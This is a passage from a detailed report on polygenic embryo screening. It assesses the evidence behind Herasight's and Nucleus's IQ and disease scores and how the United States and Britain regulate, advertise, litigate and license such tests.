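Herasight's claimed gain of 7.3 points is above this limit, but the two figures are on different scales because the 7.3 points are corrected for error in the intelligence tests and the 14% is not. With the same correction, assuming a test reliability of about 0.6, the limit would rise from 14% to about 23%. The correction raises Herasight's own figure from 12.6% to about 20%.

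On either scale, the company's score would have captured almost nine-tenths of what common variants can directly predict, a remarkable result for any polygenic score. It isn't impossible, since the 14% estimate is uncertain and the score covers about seven million variants, some of them less common. A more recent analysis of whole genomes put the total contribution of common and rare variants at 33% to 40%, although it did not separate out direct effects. But outsiders should test a score that comes so close to its estimated limit.

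Gusev also points out that when the same person takes an IQ test twice, about a month apart, the scores differ by about eight points on average. That is more than the gain from choosing among ten embryos. The comparison shows how small the gain is, but test errors do not cancel it, because they go in both directions and average out over many children.

### How often the higher score is right

An average gain of a few points leaves plenty of room for the prediction to be wrong about a particular child. Take two embryos from the same parents that both become children. The chance that the one with the higher score also has the higher ability is

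½ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π

where ρ is the correlation between the siblings' difference in score and their difference in ability. If r is the correlation between siblings' abilities, then

ρ = δ ÷ √(2 × (1 − r))

Siblings' abilities correlate at very roughly 0.45. With Herasight's δ of 0.448, ρ is 0.448 ÷ √1.1, or 0.43, and the chance is about 64%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If δ were 0.26, as the twin results might suggest, the chance would be 58%.

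Under the same assumptions, a child from the highest-scoring of five embryos would have an expected IQ 5.5 points above the average for that couple's possible children, with a standard deviation of more than ten points. About three in ten such children would still be below that average.

These figures are for the whole of a child's development in an ordinary range of homes and schools, and they depend on several assumptions that will often fail:

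- Every embryo would lead to a birth. If only half of transfers worked, the gain from five embryos would fall from 5.5 points to about 3.1.
- The parents choose on intelligence alone. If they gave equal weight to an unrelated health score, the gain would fall to about 3.9 points. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight discusses why most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.
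- The parents' own scores are unrelated. In fact people tend to choose partners of similar education and intelligence, and Gusev cites a correlation of 0.23 between partners' IQs. This makes siblings' scores vary less, relative to the population, than the formula assumes. A correlation of 0.1 between the parents' scores would lower the gain by about 5%.
- Genes affect ability in the same way in the next generation. Most of the evidence comes from people who went to school in Britain decades ago, and nobody can yet say how well it applies to children born now.

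Many couples also have fewer than five embryos, and with a single embryo the gain is zero.

### Families of other ancestries

Herasight used the ABCD study to test how well its score works in American children of non-European ancestry. For each group, the table gives the size of the association relative to children of European ancestry, and what the gain from choosing among five embryos would be if the direct effect fell in the same proportion.

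| Ancestry | Children tested | Association, relative to European ancestry | Gain from the best of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 5,673 | 100% | 5.5 points |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1,985 | 89% | 4.9 points |
| South Asian | 42 | 88% | 4.9 points |
| African American | 1,491 | 66% | 3.6 points |
| East Asian | 136 | 59% | 3.3 points |

The figures for South and East Asian children come from very small samples. The standard error for the 88% is 41 percentage points, so that figure is almost useless to a South Asian couple. African Americans typically have about one-fifth European ancestry. The loss is probably greater for people of wholly West African ancestry, since similar scores kept only about 53% of their association among Nigerians.

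These comparisons are between unrelated children in one country, not siblings. Gusev's figures suggest that the country matters too. An older IQ score accounted for 2.6% of the variation among British people but only 0.6% among people from Poland, 0.5% among people from China and 0.6% among people from Nigeria. Poles are genetically much closer to the British than Nigerians are, yet the score lost as much accuracy among Poles. Gusev attributes the unusually large loss for IQ partly to differences in upbringing and social environment that a score can pick up in one society but that may not exist in another.

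### What else the score selects

Choosing an embryo for intelligence could also change other traits through pleiotropy. Earlier studies found that some variants associated with higher cognitive ability are also associated with autism and anorexia. Herasight looked for such effects in 20 psychological traits among children of European ancestry in the ABCD study. Children with higher scores had slightly fewer symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and fewer psychotic-like experiences. They did not have more autistic traits.

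This is reassuring, but the researchers compared unrelated children, whose families differ in many ways. A home with educated parents could both raise a child's test results and reduce behaviour problems. The children were also nine or ten, an age when few people have developed anorexia or schizophrenia.

The tests of physical illness did compare siblings, covering 19 diseases in up to 17,661 UK Biobank families. Higher scores were associated with lower rates of all five diseases of the heart, circulation and metabolism, but only the result for high blood pressure was statistically significant after correcting for the number of diseases tested. There was no sign of an effect on Alzheimer's disease, but the sample had only 461 cases.

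The researchers also compared siblings and found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.154 standard deviations more education, 0.157 higher occupational status and 0.104 higher family income. The best of ten embryos scores about 1.1 standard deviations above the average embryo, which would mean about 0.17 standard deviations more education. Siblings with higher scores were also more satisfied with their friendships and slightly less neurotic, but they were no happier overall and no more satisfied with their work. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect on happiness, but these results don't support parents' hope that a higher IQ will make their child happier.

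### What outsiders can check

Herasight did not publish the weights of its score or the full method for calculating them. It says they belong to a commercial product. The paper describes the method only in general terms.

In a note printed with the paper, the journal's editor explains how it was reviewed. All three reviewers at first asked for the full details of the algorithm. The researchers dealt with the other comments but refused this request. Two reviewers then accepted the refusal, and the third strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless it included the details. The editor found that other publishers' policies mostly leave the decision to editors, and accepted the paper. The editor writes that acceptance "is not an endorsement" and discloses that one of the journal's associate editors consults for Herasight but took no part in the decision.

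According to the editor, outsiders cannot verify how much variation the score predicts, though they can verify other findings. For example, any researcher with access to UK Biobank and ABCD can repeat the analysis with the public version of the score and check whether its direct effect holds up among siblings. But the gains of 5.5 and 7.3 points depend on the commercial version.

In 1913, David Heron checked the Eugenics Record Office's theory of feeble-mindedness and could count the exceptions because the office had published its family tables. Herasight's evidence is much stronger than the office's, but readers have to trust that the company built its final score as described and without mistakes.

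An independent group could test Herasight's score even if the company keeps the weights secret. The group could send Herasight the genomes of several thousand siblings, withhold their intelligence test results, and compare those results with the scores the company returns. The comparison would also show whether the score comes as close to Gusev's limit as the paper implies.

Herasight has itself asked its competitors for openness, writing in its article on disease scores that customers can hardly know whether the results mean anything unless companies validate their scores properly "and are transparent with their methodology". When Herasight launched in 2025, it called Nucleus's predictions misleading and unreliable, according to Astral Codex Ten. That criticism concerned Nucleus's older scores. Nucleus released its Vitruvian models more than a year later and says its new intelligence score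 is about as accurate as Herasight's.

In *Genomics Goes Public*, Nucleus Genomics announced Origin, a family of nine models whose weights anyone can download and test. Origin predicts health and longevity, so its release does not help anyone check a prediction of IQ.

Both companies calculated their gains from adults or children who were never screened as embryos. Researchers could test for a gain in screened children sooner than they could for heart disease, because intelligence can be measured in childhood. If choosing the best of five embryos raised IQ by 5.5 points, a study would need about 120 of these children, and as many from similar couples who had not used a score, to detect the gain by the usual statistical standards. If failed transfers and fewer embryos reduced the gain to two points, the study would need about 900 children in each group. Couples who pay for an intelligence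 score may also differ from other IVF patients in education and income, and those differences could be associated with a gap of more than two points in their children's IQ.

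## The United States: laboratory rules, advertising and state law

In most American states, a company can sell an embryo score without first showing any public body that the score predicts anything. Several bodies have authority over the laboratories, the software or the advertisements, but each examines only part of the service.

| Body | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) | How well a laboratory carries out its tests | Does not ask whether a score predicts disease or helps patients |
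| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Test kits, equipment and some software | Does not review tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself |
| New York State | Certain laboratory tests, before their first use | Covers only that state |
| National Advertising Division (NAD) | Whether the evidence supports an advertisement | Can only make recommendations |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Whether an advertisement is deceptive | Acts after the advertisement has run |
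| Civil courts | Whether a customer has suffered harm | The customer has to prove it |

### What a laboratory inspection covers

CMS, the agency that runs the public Medicare programme, also enforces the federal laboratory law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). A laboratory needs a certificate from CMS or accreditation from an organisation that CMS approves. The Congressional Research Service's *District Court Rules FDA Lacks Authority to Regulate Laboratory Developed Tests* (2025) summarises the main duties. Qualified staff must do the testing, and a director must make sure the methods are "capable of providing the quality of results required for patient care". The laboratory must also calibrate and maintain its equipment, and demonstrate several times a year that its tests perform properly.

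For an embryo score, these checks mostly concern the reading of the DNA, which laboratories already do well. They can catch a faulty machine or a careless technician. But if a laboratory read every variant correctly and then multiplied each one by a fixed random number, it would report the same worthless score every time, and the checks would probably not reveal the problem. Geneticists call accurate reading of the DNA "analytical validity" and accurate prediction of the disease "clinical validity". CLIA deals mainly with analytical validity, and it does not require evidence of clinical utility.

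CLIA also applies only to tests that provide information for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease, or for assessing human health. A breast cancer score fits that description fairly well, but a prediction of eye colour does not, and a company could argue that a prediction of IQ does not either.

### The FDA's rule and the Texas court

The FDA can ask makers of medical devices for evidence that their products work. It sorts devices into three classes by risk, and makers of the riskiest generally need its approval before they can sell them. The agency had long held that laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and uses, were devices. But in practice it left them alone and focused on kits that companies sell to other laboratories or to the public.

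As these tests became more complex, the FDA and Congress reconsidered how to oversee them. The VALID Act, a Senate proposal for a new system of oversight, failed in 2022. The FDA then issued its own rule on 6 May 2024. The rule added a few words to the definition of diagnostic products to include those whose manufacturer "is a laboratory". Its requirements would have taken effect over about four years, beginning with the reporting of harm and of corrections to tests.

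Even this rule would have allowed some embryo scores to be sold without review. The FDA did not intend to require premarket review of tests on sale before 6 May 2024 unless laboratories changed them significantly. Genomic Prediction and Orchid were selling scores by then. Nucleus and Herasight launched their embryo services a year later, so these would have had a weaker claim to the exemption.

Two trade and professional groups, the American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology, sued along with other plaintiffs. On 31 March 2025 a federal district court in eastern Texas ruled for them. The Congressional Research Service sets out the court's reasoning, which had three main parts:

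- **The definition of a device.** The statute lists items such as instruments, machines and implants, then adds "other similar or related" articles. The FDA argued that a test system was an "apparatus" or a "contrivance". The court replied that everything else on the list was a physical object, so those two words must also mean physical objects, and the phrase at the end could cover only similar things. A laboratory test, it held, is a service.
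- **The rest of the statute.** The law regulates devices that enter interstate commerce and refers to their manufacturers. The court thought that this language suited a company that ships test kits and did not suit a laboratory that examines a sample for a doctor.
- **The existence of CLIA.** Congress had already written a law for laboratories. The record of the 1988 amendments discusses how they overlap with Medicare and state rules but does not mention the FDA, which the court took as a sign that Congress had not expected the agency to have a role.

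The court cancelled the whole rule. It was deciding which agency Congress had put in charge of laboratory tests, not whether the tests were accurate. The FDA did not appeal, according to *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA*, an industry guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The agency formally withdrew the rule in September 2025.

Congress could still fill the gap. On 19 May 2026 Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced the Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act. The bill would confirm that laboratory-developed tests are not devices and put them under an expanded CLIA, with requirements on test validity, transparency and oversight after a test goes on sale. If "validity" came to include clinical validity, a company would have to show that its disease scores predict disease. Arnold & Porter warned that little time remained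 to pass legislation before the November elections. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

CMS has prepared a request for public comments on the CLIA regulations, and the White House budget office finished reviewing the request on 7 July 2026. Such requests often come before proposed rule changes, but they do not change any rules themselves.

### Companies that receive only data

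Some companies score embryos without handling any cells. When Nucleus launched its embryo service in 2025, customers could have Genomic Prediction test their embryos, then send the raw data to Nucleus. According to Astral Codex Ten, Genomic Prediction reported only health risks, while Nucleus added predictions of traits such as IQ, height and handedness.

With this arrangement, CLIA clearly applies to the laboratory that reads the DNA, but less clearly to the company that calculates the score. The law defines a laboratory as a facility that examines material from the human body, and a data file is not such material. A regulator could argue that the calculation is the last step of a test that began with a biopsy. Otherwise, a laboratory could have another company do the part of the work most likely to mislead patients, and CLIA would not cover that part.

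The FDA has a stronger claim to regulate software. It still treats some as a medical device, including software that companies intend for analysing medical information for clinical use. Arnold & Porter notes that this can apply even when the test itself is a laboratory service, and that "intended use" depends partly on how a company describes and markets its product.

Nucleus appears to have planned for this. According to TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics launches embryo IQ and disease screening* (2025), a summary of an interview with its founder, Kian Sadeghi, the company stays outside the device rules by not recommending which embryo to implant and by presenting its trait predictions as something other than medical diagnosis. That defence is plausible for eye colour but weaker for diabetes or breast cancer, where customers buy the score to avoid a disease. The slogan "Have your best baby"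 also comes close to advice about which embryo to choose.

A company could also cite the Texas ruling and argue that software, like a laboratory service, is not a physical object and therefore not a device. But in 2016 Congress listed several kinds of software that are not devices, which would have been pointless if no software could be a device. One exemption covers programs that support decisions by health professionals, so it would not obviously cover a report for parents.

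The FDA has the power to test these arguments but may not use it. Arnold & Porter describes the agency's enforcement in this area as limited, perhaps because the agency wants to avoid another lawsuit. The firm expects the FDA to focus on serious dangers, such as missed diagnoses of life-threatening disease.

### New York's review before use

New York requires a state permit for laboratories that test samples from its residents. For certain laboratory-developed tests, the state also reviews the evidence, including evidence of clinical validity, before a laboratory may use them. Of the American checks on laboratory tests, this review comes closest to testing whether a score predicts what the company says it predicts.

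In November 2025 Nucleus put up more than 1,000 advertisements in New York's subway, with claims such as "IQ is 50% genetic", although it could not offer its service in the state, according to TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics subway ad blitz triggers fraud allegations and a competitor lawsuit* (2025). The permit rules are the most likely reason, but they did not stop the company from advertising to New Yorkers, who could become customers through a clinic in another state. The 50% in the slogan refers to the heritability of IQ, not to the accuracy of the company's score.

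### The advertising decision against Nucleus

The most detailed official criticism of an embryo score has come from the advertising industry, through the National Advertising Division (NAD). The NAD is part of BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for business. Its staff lawyers compare an advertisement with the advertiser's evidence and publish a decision. Competitors bring many of the cases, but the NAD can also start its own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Stay Advised* (2026) describes a case the NAD started against Viome, which sells a home saliva test for signs of mouth and throat cancer. Viome changed a claim that its test was substantially more accurate than current screening, and agreed to comply with the decision.

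On 11 September 2026 the NAD recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims for its service, Nucleus IVF+. Radar Digital does not say who brought the case, but it reports the conclusions:

- **IQ.** The evidence did not show that Nucleus could accurately identify the embryo that would have the highest IQ as an adult.
- **Height, eye colour and hair colour.** The advertisements suggested that the company could predict these traits reliably, and the NAD questioned whether it could.
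- **Disease.** The NAD raised the same objection to claims about differences between individual embryos in their risk of certain diseases.

Nucleus's own figures support the conclusion on IQ. If five embryos from one couple all grew up, the one with the highest score would have the highest IQ about 37% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. With ten embryos, the figure would be about a quarter, compared with 10%. These estimates assume that the score predicts ability as well as the company reports and that siblings' abilities correlate at 0.45.

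The objections on height and eye colour are more surprising, because DNA predicts both traits much better than it predicts IQ. They probably concern how much certainty the advertisements promised. Davis Wright Tremaine concluded from a different case, about the supplement company Niagen, that the evidence must fit the message consumers are likely to receive, whatever scientific framing the advertiser prefers. A customer who sees a prediction of brown eyes is unlikely to read it as a probability.

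Nucleus disagreed with the decision and said it would appeal. A panel of the National Advertising Review Board, drawn mostly from the industry, hears appeals. Two months after the decision, Radar Digital reported no result.

Neither body can fine a company or order it to do anything. If an advertiser refuses to take part or to comply, the NAD can refer the case to the FTC, which then decides whether to investigate. Many companies comply to avoid a referral and bad publicity. But the NAD's recommendations concern how Nucleus describes its predictions, so the company could follow all of them and still sell an IQ score. In early December 2026, CBS News reported that Nucleus was still offering predictions of intelligence, height and eye colour.

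### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. It expects companies to have reliable scientific evidence before making a health claim. Its authority does not depend on whether a product is a device or a laboratory test, so it covers an IQ score as well as a cancer score.

In July 2026 the FTC finalised an order against TruHeight, a company that sold supplements for children and teenagers. The agency alleged that TruHeight had advertised them as increasing height without adequate scientific support. *FTC finalizes TruHeight order over supplement growth claims* (Stern, 2026) reports that the company must pay $750,000 and accept strict limits on its advertising. Embryo companies have better evidence, since they have tested their height scores on adults, but the same standard would apply to any claim that went beyond those tests.

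The FTC has also taken action against a DNA testing company, CRI Genetics, over claims about its ancestry tests, BioWorld reported in November 2023. The FTC and California's attorney general said the company had exaggerated the accuracy of its reports. CRI Genetics agreed to pay $700,000.

Courts have recently made the FTC's work harder. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not use its usual type of federal lawsuit to get money back for consumers. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has thrown out a false-advertising order that the FTC had issued through its own administrative process. A company based elsewhere can generally appeal to that court if it does business in one of those states. The FTC can still ask a federal judge to stop a deceptive advertisement, but the order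 may come after parents who relied on the advertisement have had their child.

### Why patients find it hard to sue

In June 2026 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed a proposed class action against a chain of fertility clinics over its marketing of preimplantation genetic testing. According to Law360's *Fertility Chain Beats Suit Alleging Bogus Embryo Test Claims*, the judge found that none of the patients had claimed that their own tests were inaccurate or had caused a miscarriage or failed pregnancy.

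That reasoning would create a bigger obstacle for buyers of polygenic scores. A patient can sometimes show that a chromosome test was wrong, such as when an embryo that the laboratory called abnormal develops into a healthy baby. But if a company puts a child's risk of a disease at 3% and the child gets it, the forecast may still have been correct. To show that the company's forecasts were wrong, someone would have to compare them with the outcomes of many children.

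Parents who prove that a laboratory made a mistake may still lose in court. Suppose a laboratory mixes up two embryos, so that the parents choose one with a 5% risk of a disease instead of one with a 3% risk, and the child gets the disease. The mix-up added two of the five percentage points, so it accounts for 40% of the child's risk. Civil courts usually require proof that the mistake more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50%. Most differences in risk between one couple's embryos are too small to meet that standard.

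Parents might do better to claim that misleading advertising led them to pay for something worthless. They would have to show that the advertisement was false, but the only harm they would need to prove is financial loss. The consumer law firm Migliaccio & Rathod is looking into such claims. Its *Nucleus and Orchid Embryo Testing Investigation* argues that both companies may have overstated the accuracy of their scores. An investigation of this kind is partly a search for clients and is not a lawsuit.

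Competitors can also sue over false advertising, and they have the expertise to examine a score. TBPN Digest reported that a competitor had sued Nucleus by November 2025. But companies sue to protect their own business, and patients may learn nothing about either company's accuracy from a settlement.

### Attorneys general and state embryo law

Every state has a consumer protection law that its attorney general can enforce without waiting for the federal government. California's attorney general enforced that state's law in the CRI Genetics case. These laws share a weakness with the FTC's powers, since officials usually act only after a company has made its claims.

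States also regulate fertility clinics. ASRM (2026) reported in June that Tennessee had made membership of the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology (SART) mandatory. SART is a professional body for IVF clinics, closely linked to ASRM, and expects members to follow ASRM's guidance. ASRM advises against offering polygenic screening, so compulsory membership might give that advice some legal weight in Tennessee, depending on how strictly SART and the state enforced it.

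Other state laws affect what happens to embryos that parents do not choose. In February 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos outside the womb counted as children under the state's wrongful death law. Several clinics stopped treatment until the legislature gave them legal protection a few weeks later. The ruling did not concern genetic scores, but a state that restricted the discarding of embryos would make it harder to create ten embryos and use only one or two.

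### What the genetic non-discrimination law leaves out

An embryo's score may stay on file for the child's whole life. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) bars health insurers from using genetic information to refuse cover or set premiums, and bars employers with at least 15 workers from using it in hiring, firing or promotion. The law explicitly includes genetic information about embryos that a person or family member legally holds during fertility treatment.

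GINA does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. A child's embryo report might give a 36% lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease, the figure Orchid lists for a score two standard deviations above average. Fifty years later, a health insurer could not use that number, but a company selling long-term care insurance, which covers the nursing care people with Alzheimer's often need, could ask about it in most states and charge more. Florida has barred life, disability and long-term care insurers from using genetic test results in this way since 2020, but a family can't be sure which state the child will live in.

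The child would bear this cost without having agreed to the test, and the insurer might use the score even if it was inaccurate. GINA also does not regulate how accurate a test must be, which traits a company may score, or what parents do with the results. It prohibits certain kinds of discrimination against people already born, so it does not apply to the choice between embryos.

### Who counts the embryos and follows the children

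A 1992 federal law calls for fertility clinics to report their pregnancy and live birth rates to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which publishes them. The law does not require clinics to report an embryo's polygenic scores or to follow the child's health and development.

The available numbers on polygenic screening therefore come mostly from the companies, which are vague even about how many babies have been born after screening. Without a list of these children, researchers cannot compare the forecasts with the children's outcomes, even for conditions that appear early in life.

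Researchers could follow children born after polygenic screening. In October 2025 the research institute of Inception Fertility, a group of fertility clinics, started a registry of children born from embryos with abnormal chromosome results. According to *Inception Research Institute Launches Groundbreaking Study on Outcomes from Non-Euploid Embryo Transfers* (2025), the institute will observe their development through childhood, and two testing companies are taking part. A similar registry for polygenic screening would have to last much longer, and parents would need to consent. It would also have to record how the forecasts turned out, which the state boards did not do, although they kept case files on the people they sterilised.

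### The case against more regulation

Some opponents of further rules appeal to reproductive freedom. IVF patients already have to choose among their embryos, and the state does not usually ask them to justify the choice. In an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026), a representative of one company describes its customers as people who "don't want to simply roll the dice". Parents can already select for traits in other ways. Komando mentions a friend who picked an egg donor from an online catalogue with photographs, heights, school grades and essays, and settled on a tall volleyball player with perfect grades. An official list of permitted traits would also return the government to judging which inherited differences matter, as the eugenics boards did.

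This is a strong argument against banning selection for particular traits, but a much weaker one against requiring accurate scores, because parents who receive a misleading score are not making the choice they think they are making.

Cost is a more practical objection. The FDA's rule covered laboratory tests in general, including most newborn screening and some genomic tests for cancer. Hospitals often develop such tests for small numbers of patients, and some would have stopped offering them if the tests had needed federal approval. The extra costs could also raise the price of embryo scores, which already only fairly wealthy people can afford.

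Regulation could also slow improvement. Companies have replaced their scores every year or two as larger datasets became available, and a long review of each version would leave parents with older, less accurate scores. If regulators demanded proof that screening makes children healthier, they would in effect ban it for diseases that appear late in life. Official approval might also persuade more parents to buy a test of little use to them.

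These objections apply mainly to rules that require long trials or cover every laboratory test. A narrower rule could require each company to submit its scores to an independent test on siblings. Such a test could check Herasight's IQ score, for example, without revealing its weights. The siblings' data already exist, so a test could be finished in months. Parents could still buy any score, and they would know how well it had performed in the test.

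## Britain and Europe: licensed embryo tests, research data and AI law

In Britain, a clinic may test an embryo's genes only for purposes listed by Parliament. Ranking embryos by polygenic score is not one of them, however accurate the score. But the restriction applies to clinics, and some patients have had their embryos scored abroad.

### The permitted purposes and the list of conditions

Parliament added the list in 2008, when it amended the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. A licence can authorise an embryo test only to establish:

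- whether the embryo has an abnormality of a gene, chromosome or mitochondrion (a part of the cell with its own DNA) that may affect its capacity to result in a live birth;
- whether it has such an abnormality, in a case where there is a "particular risk" of one;
- its sex, where there is a particular risk of a serious condition that affects one sex only or mainly;
- whether the child's tissue would match that of a seriously ill sibling who needs, for example, bone marrow;
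- whose eggs and sperm produced the embryo, if that has become uncertain.

Tests for inherited disease come under the "particular risk" purpose. For these, the HFEA must also be satisfied that a person with the abnormality has a "significant risk" of a serious disability, illness or other medical condition.

The act also bars clinics from preferring an embryo known to have such an abnormality to one not known to have it. For instance, if the HFEA regards an inherited form of deafness as serious, a deaf couple cannot choose an affected embryo over an unaffected one.

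To test for a new condition, a clinic applies on a patient's behalf to the HFEA's Statutory Approvals Committee, which meets monthly. Members use a decision tree, HFEA's *PGT-M* (2025), to consider the purpose of the test, how the condition is inherited, how likely a person with the abnormality is to become ill, and how serious the illness is. They can authorise the test, refuse it or ask for more information, and they must explain their reasoning.

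The committee also receives reports on each application from an independent peer reviewer and from Genetic Alliance, a charity for people with genetic conditions, according to the HFEA (2026). The HFEA received 16 comments from the public on one application, which concerned a gene whose variants can disrupt sexual development and the adrenal glands.

Once the committee approves a condition, any clinic licensed for PGT-M can test for it. The list of approved conditions had 1,982 entries in September 2025, according to an HFEA paper on embryo testing (2025), and has since passed 2,000. The committee does not decide which patients may use an approved test, except in tissue matching, where each family needs permission.

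The HFEA reviews the list every five or six years, partly to check whether new treatments have made a condition less serious. Some approvals have become too broad. In 2010 the committee approved testing for "chromosomal rearrangements (various)" as a group. Laboratories can now detect very small rearrangements, many of which would not cause a serious condition, so the HFEA is reviewing that approval.

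### Inspections and the register

The HFEA licenses and inspects fertility clinics, and can suspend or withdraw a licence but cannot fine anyone. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), Baroness Deech, a former HFEA chair, asked for the regulator to be able to fine clinics rather than close them. Lord Winston, an IVF pioneer, was harsher, saying that inspectors had praised his research laboratory one year and given it a terrible review the next, although nothing they had praised had changed.

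The HFEA also keeps a statutory register of patients, donors, treatments and the resulting children, and researchers can apply to use it. The register would make it easier to follow children whose parents had used a particular test, but it depends on clinics to supply accurate information. Winston complained that the HFEA could not say how many frozen eggs were later fertilised or became embryos.

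### Why polygenic ranking is unlawful

The HFEA says polygenic screening fails the legal test because it cannot identify a particular abnormality of a gene, chromosome or mitochondrion. Hardly any of the common variants in a polygenic score would count as an abnormality.

In *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*, the HFEA's chief executive, Thompson, gives two more reasons. A "particular risk" exists when patients or their relatives are known carriers of a serious heritable condition, which is not the case for most users of polygenic scores. The conditions that companies score also would not meet the "significant risk" requirement.

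That last reason is stronger for some diseases than for others. By Orchid's figures, even an embryo with a very high score has a lifetime risk of schizophrenia below 3%, but for type 2 diabetes the risk is above 75%, which many people would call significant. A couple who already have a child with type 1 diabetes might also argue that they face a particular risk, but they would still fail because they could not say which abnormality the test would detect. Height and IQ are not medical conditions.

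Clinics may count chromosomes with PGT-A even if the patients have no family history of disease, a point that BioNews' *PGT-P in the UK* raises against Thompson. But PGT-A comes under the purpose concerning live births, which does not require a particular risk. The official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* give a chromosome test for likely miscarriage as an example of that purpose.

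BioNews is more convincing when it says that the law doesn't generally require a test to be proven. The HFEA's scientific advisers rated PGT-A red in 2019, yet most licensed clinics offer it. The British rules can therefore let through tests of doubtful benefit, while they would exclude a polygenic score even if it were shown to be accurate.

Sequencing has made the restriction harder to apply. A laboratory that reads an embryo's whole genome to look for one disease gene also collects the data needed for a polygenic score. In September 2025 the HFEA's board decided that clinics may use additional findings only if the original test and the finding both serve a permitted purpose. A clinic may therefore act on an unexpected result for another approved disease but not on one for a minor condition. According to the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 25 September 2025* (2025), testing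 companies could filter their results for British clinics but choose not to.

### Couples who send embryo data abroad

In late 2025 the Guardian reported that British IVF couples were sending their embryos' genetic data to American companies, which ranked the embryos by predicted IQ, height and health. Femtech World names Herasight as one of the companies. A month earlier, Cristina Hickman, an embryologist who founded the Avenues fertility clinic in London, had written to the HFEA about the practice. She said clinics faced "legal and ethical confusion".

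In its September 2025 paper, the HFEA had already considered almost exactly this case, in which a patient sends an embryo's genome to a foreign company and then asks a British clinic to select by the results. The paper marks this as "Not allowed". In December 2025, a member of the Lords asked how the government would keep foreign scores out of British clinics, and the government repeated that polygenic testing was unlawful (Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2025)).

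The first legal dispute is over whether data protection law gives patients a right to the data. Thompson says it does not, because data that a clinic cannot lawfully use to make treatment decisions is not the patient's personal data. BioNews replies that neither the courts nor the Information Commissioner, who oversees data protection, has given definitive guidance on this. Thompson's argument looks doubtful, because information is normally personal if it relates to an identifiable living person, whether or not anyone may act on it. An embryo is not a living person in that sense, but its DNA comes from its parents, so it contains information about them.

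The company scores the embryos abroad, from a computer file, so the HFEA has no authority over it. The HFEA regains authority when the patient asks a British clinic to transfer the chosen embryo. Thompson writes that a clinician who knowingly followed a polygenic ranking would be acting unlawfully and would face regulatory action.

He also cites licence condition T88, which forbids the transfer of an embryo if it, or material removed from it, has undergone an unauthorised genetic test. Read literally, this might prevent a clinic from transferring any of a couple's embryos if they had all been scored, even the one it would have chosen anyway. The couple could answer that the only test on the embryos' cells was the lawful one, and that the company merely analysed a file.

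A clinic may never know that a patient has had embryos scored abroad, because patients can say they prefer a certain embryo without giving a reason. In BioNews' *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P*, Hickman doubts that a judge would make a patient who wanted embryo number one accept embryo number three. Secrecy also hinders research, because researchers cannot tell from the register which children came from embryos scored abroad.

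### Proposals to change the law

Hickman wants Parliament to legalise polygenic testing. In BioNews' *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK*, she points out that only about a third of IVF cycles lead to a birth, and that doctors routinely use risk calculators for cancer and heart disease. Thompson objects that screening could lower a couple's chance of having a baby, because they might reject embryos that would have been healthy at birth. This is a real danger if couples discard embryos with high scores, but a smaller one if they keep them all and only change the order in which they are transferred.

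The HFEA proposed changes to the act in 2023, including wider enforcement powers, simpler consent rules and more flexibility for new science, but legalising polygenic scores was not among the main proposals. The HFEA (2026) reported that its leaders discussed law reform in March 2026 with the health department's chief scientific adviser, who agreed to consider how to take it forward. In the June debate, however, the government said it would not reform the act in the current parliamentary session. The minister, Baroness Blake, did not rule out a select committee to examine the law. Thompson says any decision on polygenic testing belongs to Parliament.

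### UK Biobank and the data behind the scores

Companies need data on large numbers of adults to build a score, so the organisations that hold such data might also restrict embryo scoring. The most important is UK Biobank. Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus all used its data to train or test their scores.

About 500,000 people aged 40 to 69 joined UK Biobank between 2006 and 2010. They agreed to long-term use of their data and samples for health-related research in the public interest, including research by companies, and they can withdraw at any time. Nobody asked them specifically about polygenic embryo screening, which was not yet on sale. Broad consent allows research that no one could have foreseen, but someone who joined to help researchers understand heart disease may object if a company uses their data to sell IQ predictions.

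University and company researchers apply to the biobank under the same general rules. They describe their project, and the biobank decides whether it is health-related and in the public interest. Successful applicants pay a fee and sign an agreement that forbids them to identify participants. The biobank examines the proposed research more closely than the products that may come from it.

The Guardian reported in October 2024 that Heliospect, an American company that had used UK Biobank data, was offering to rank embryos by IQ. Jonathan Anomaly, now at Herasight, worked for Heliospect at the time. UK Biobank said Heliospect's use of the data appeared consistent with its access conditions. UK Biobank could interpret "health-related" more strictly and refuse projects on embryo IQ.

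Refusing companies access to biobank data would have limited effect, because anyone can download the published results of many GWAS that used it. Herasight built the public version of its intelligence score from such results. Companies would find it harder to replace the individual records of siblings, which they need for within-family validation. A ban could leave scores on sale while removing the best way to check them.

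Access rules have also failed to prevent researchers from misusing genetic data to make claims about race. In 2019 Bryan Pesta of Cleveland State University and several co-authors published a paper that attributed racial differences in test scores partly to genes, using data on young Americans that Pesta had obtained from the US National Institutes of Health. The university dismissed Pesta in 2022 after an investigation into the use of the data. In January 2026 The New York Times reported that a group of fringe researchers had similarly misused data on more than 20,000 American children, including data from the ABCD study, which Herasight used to test its intelligence score.

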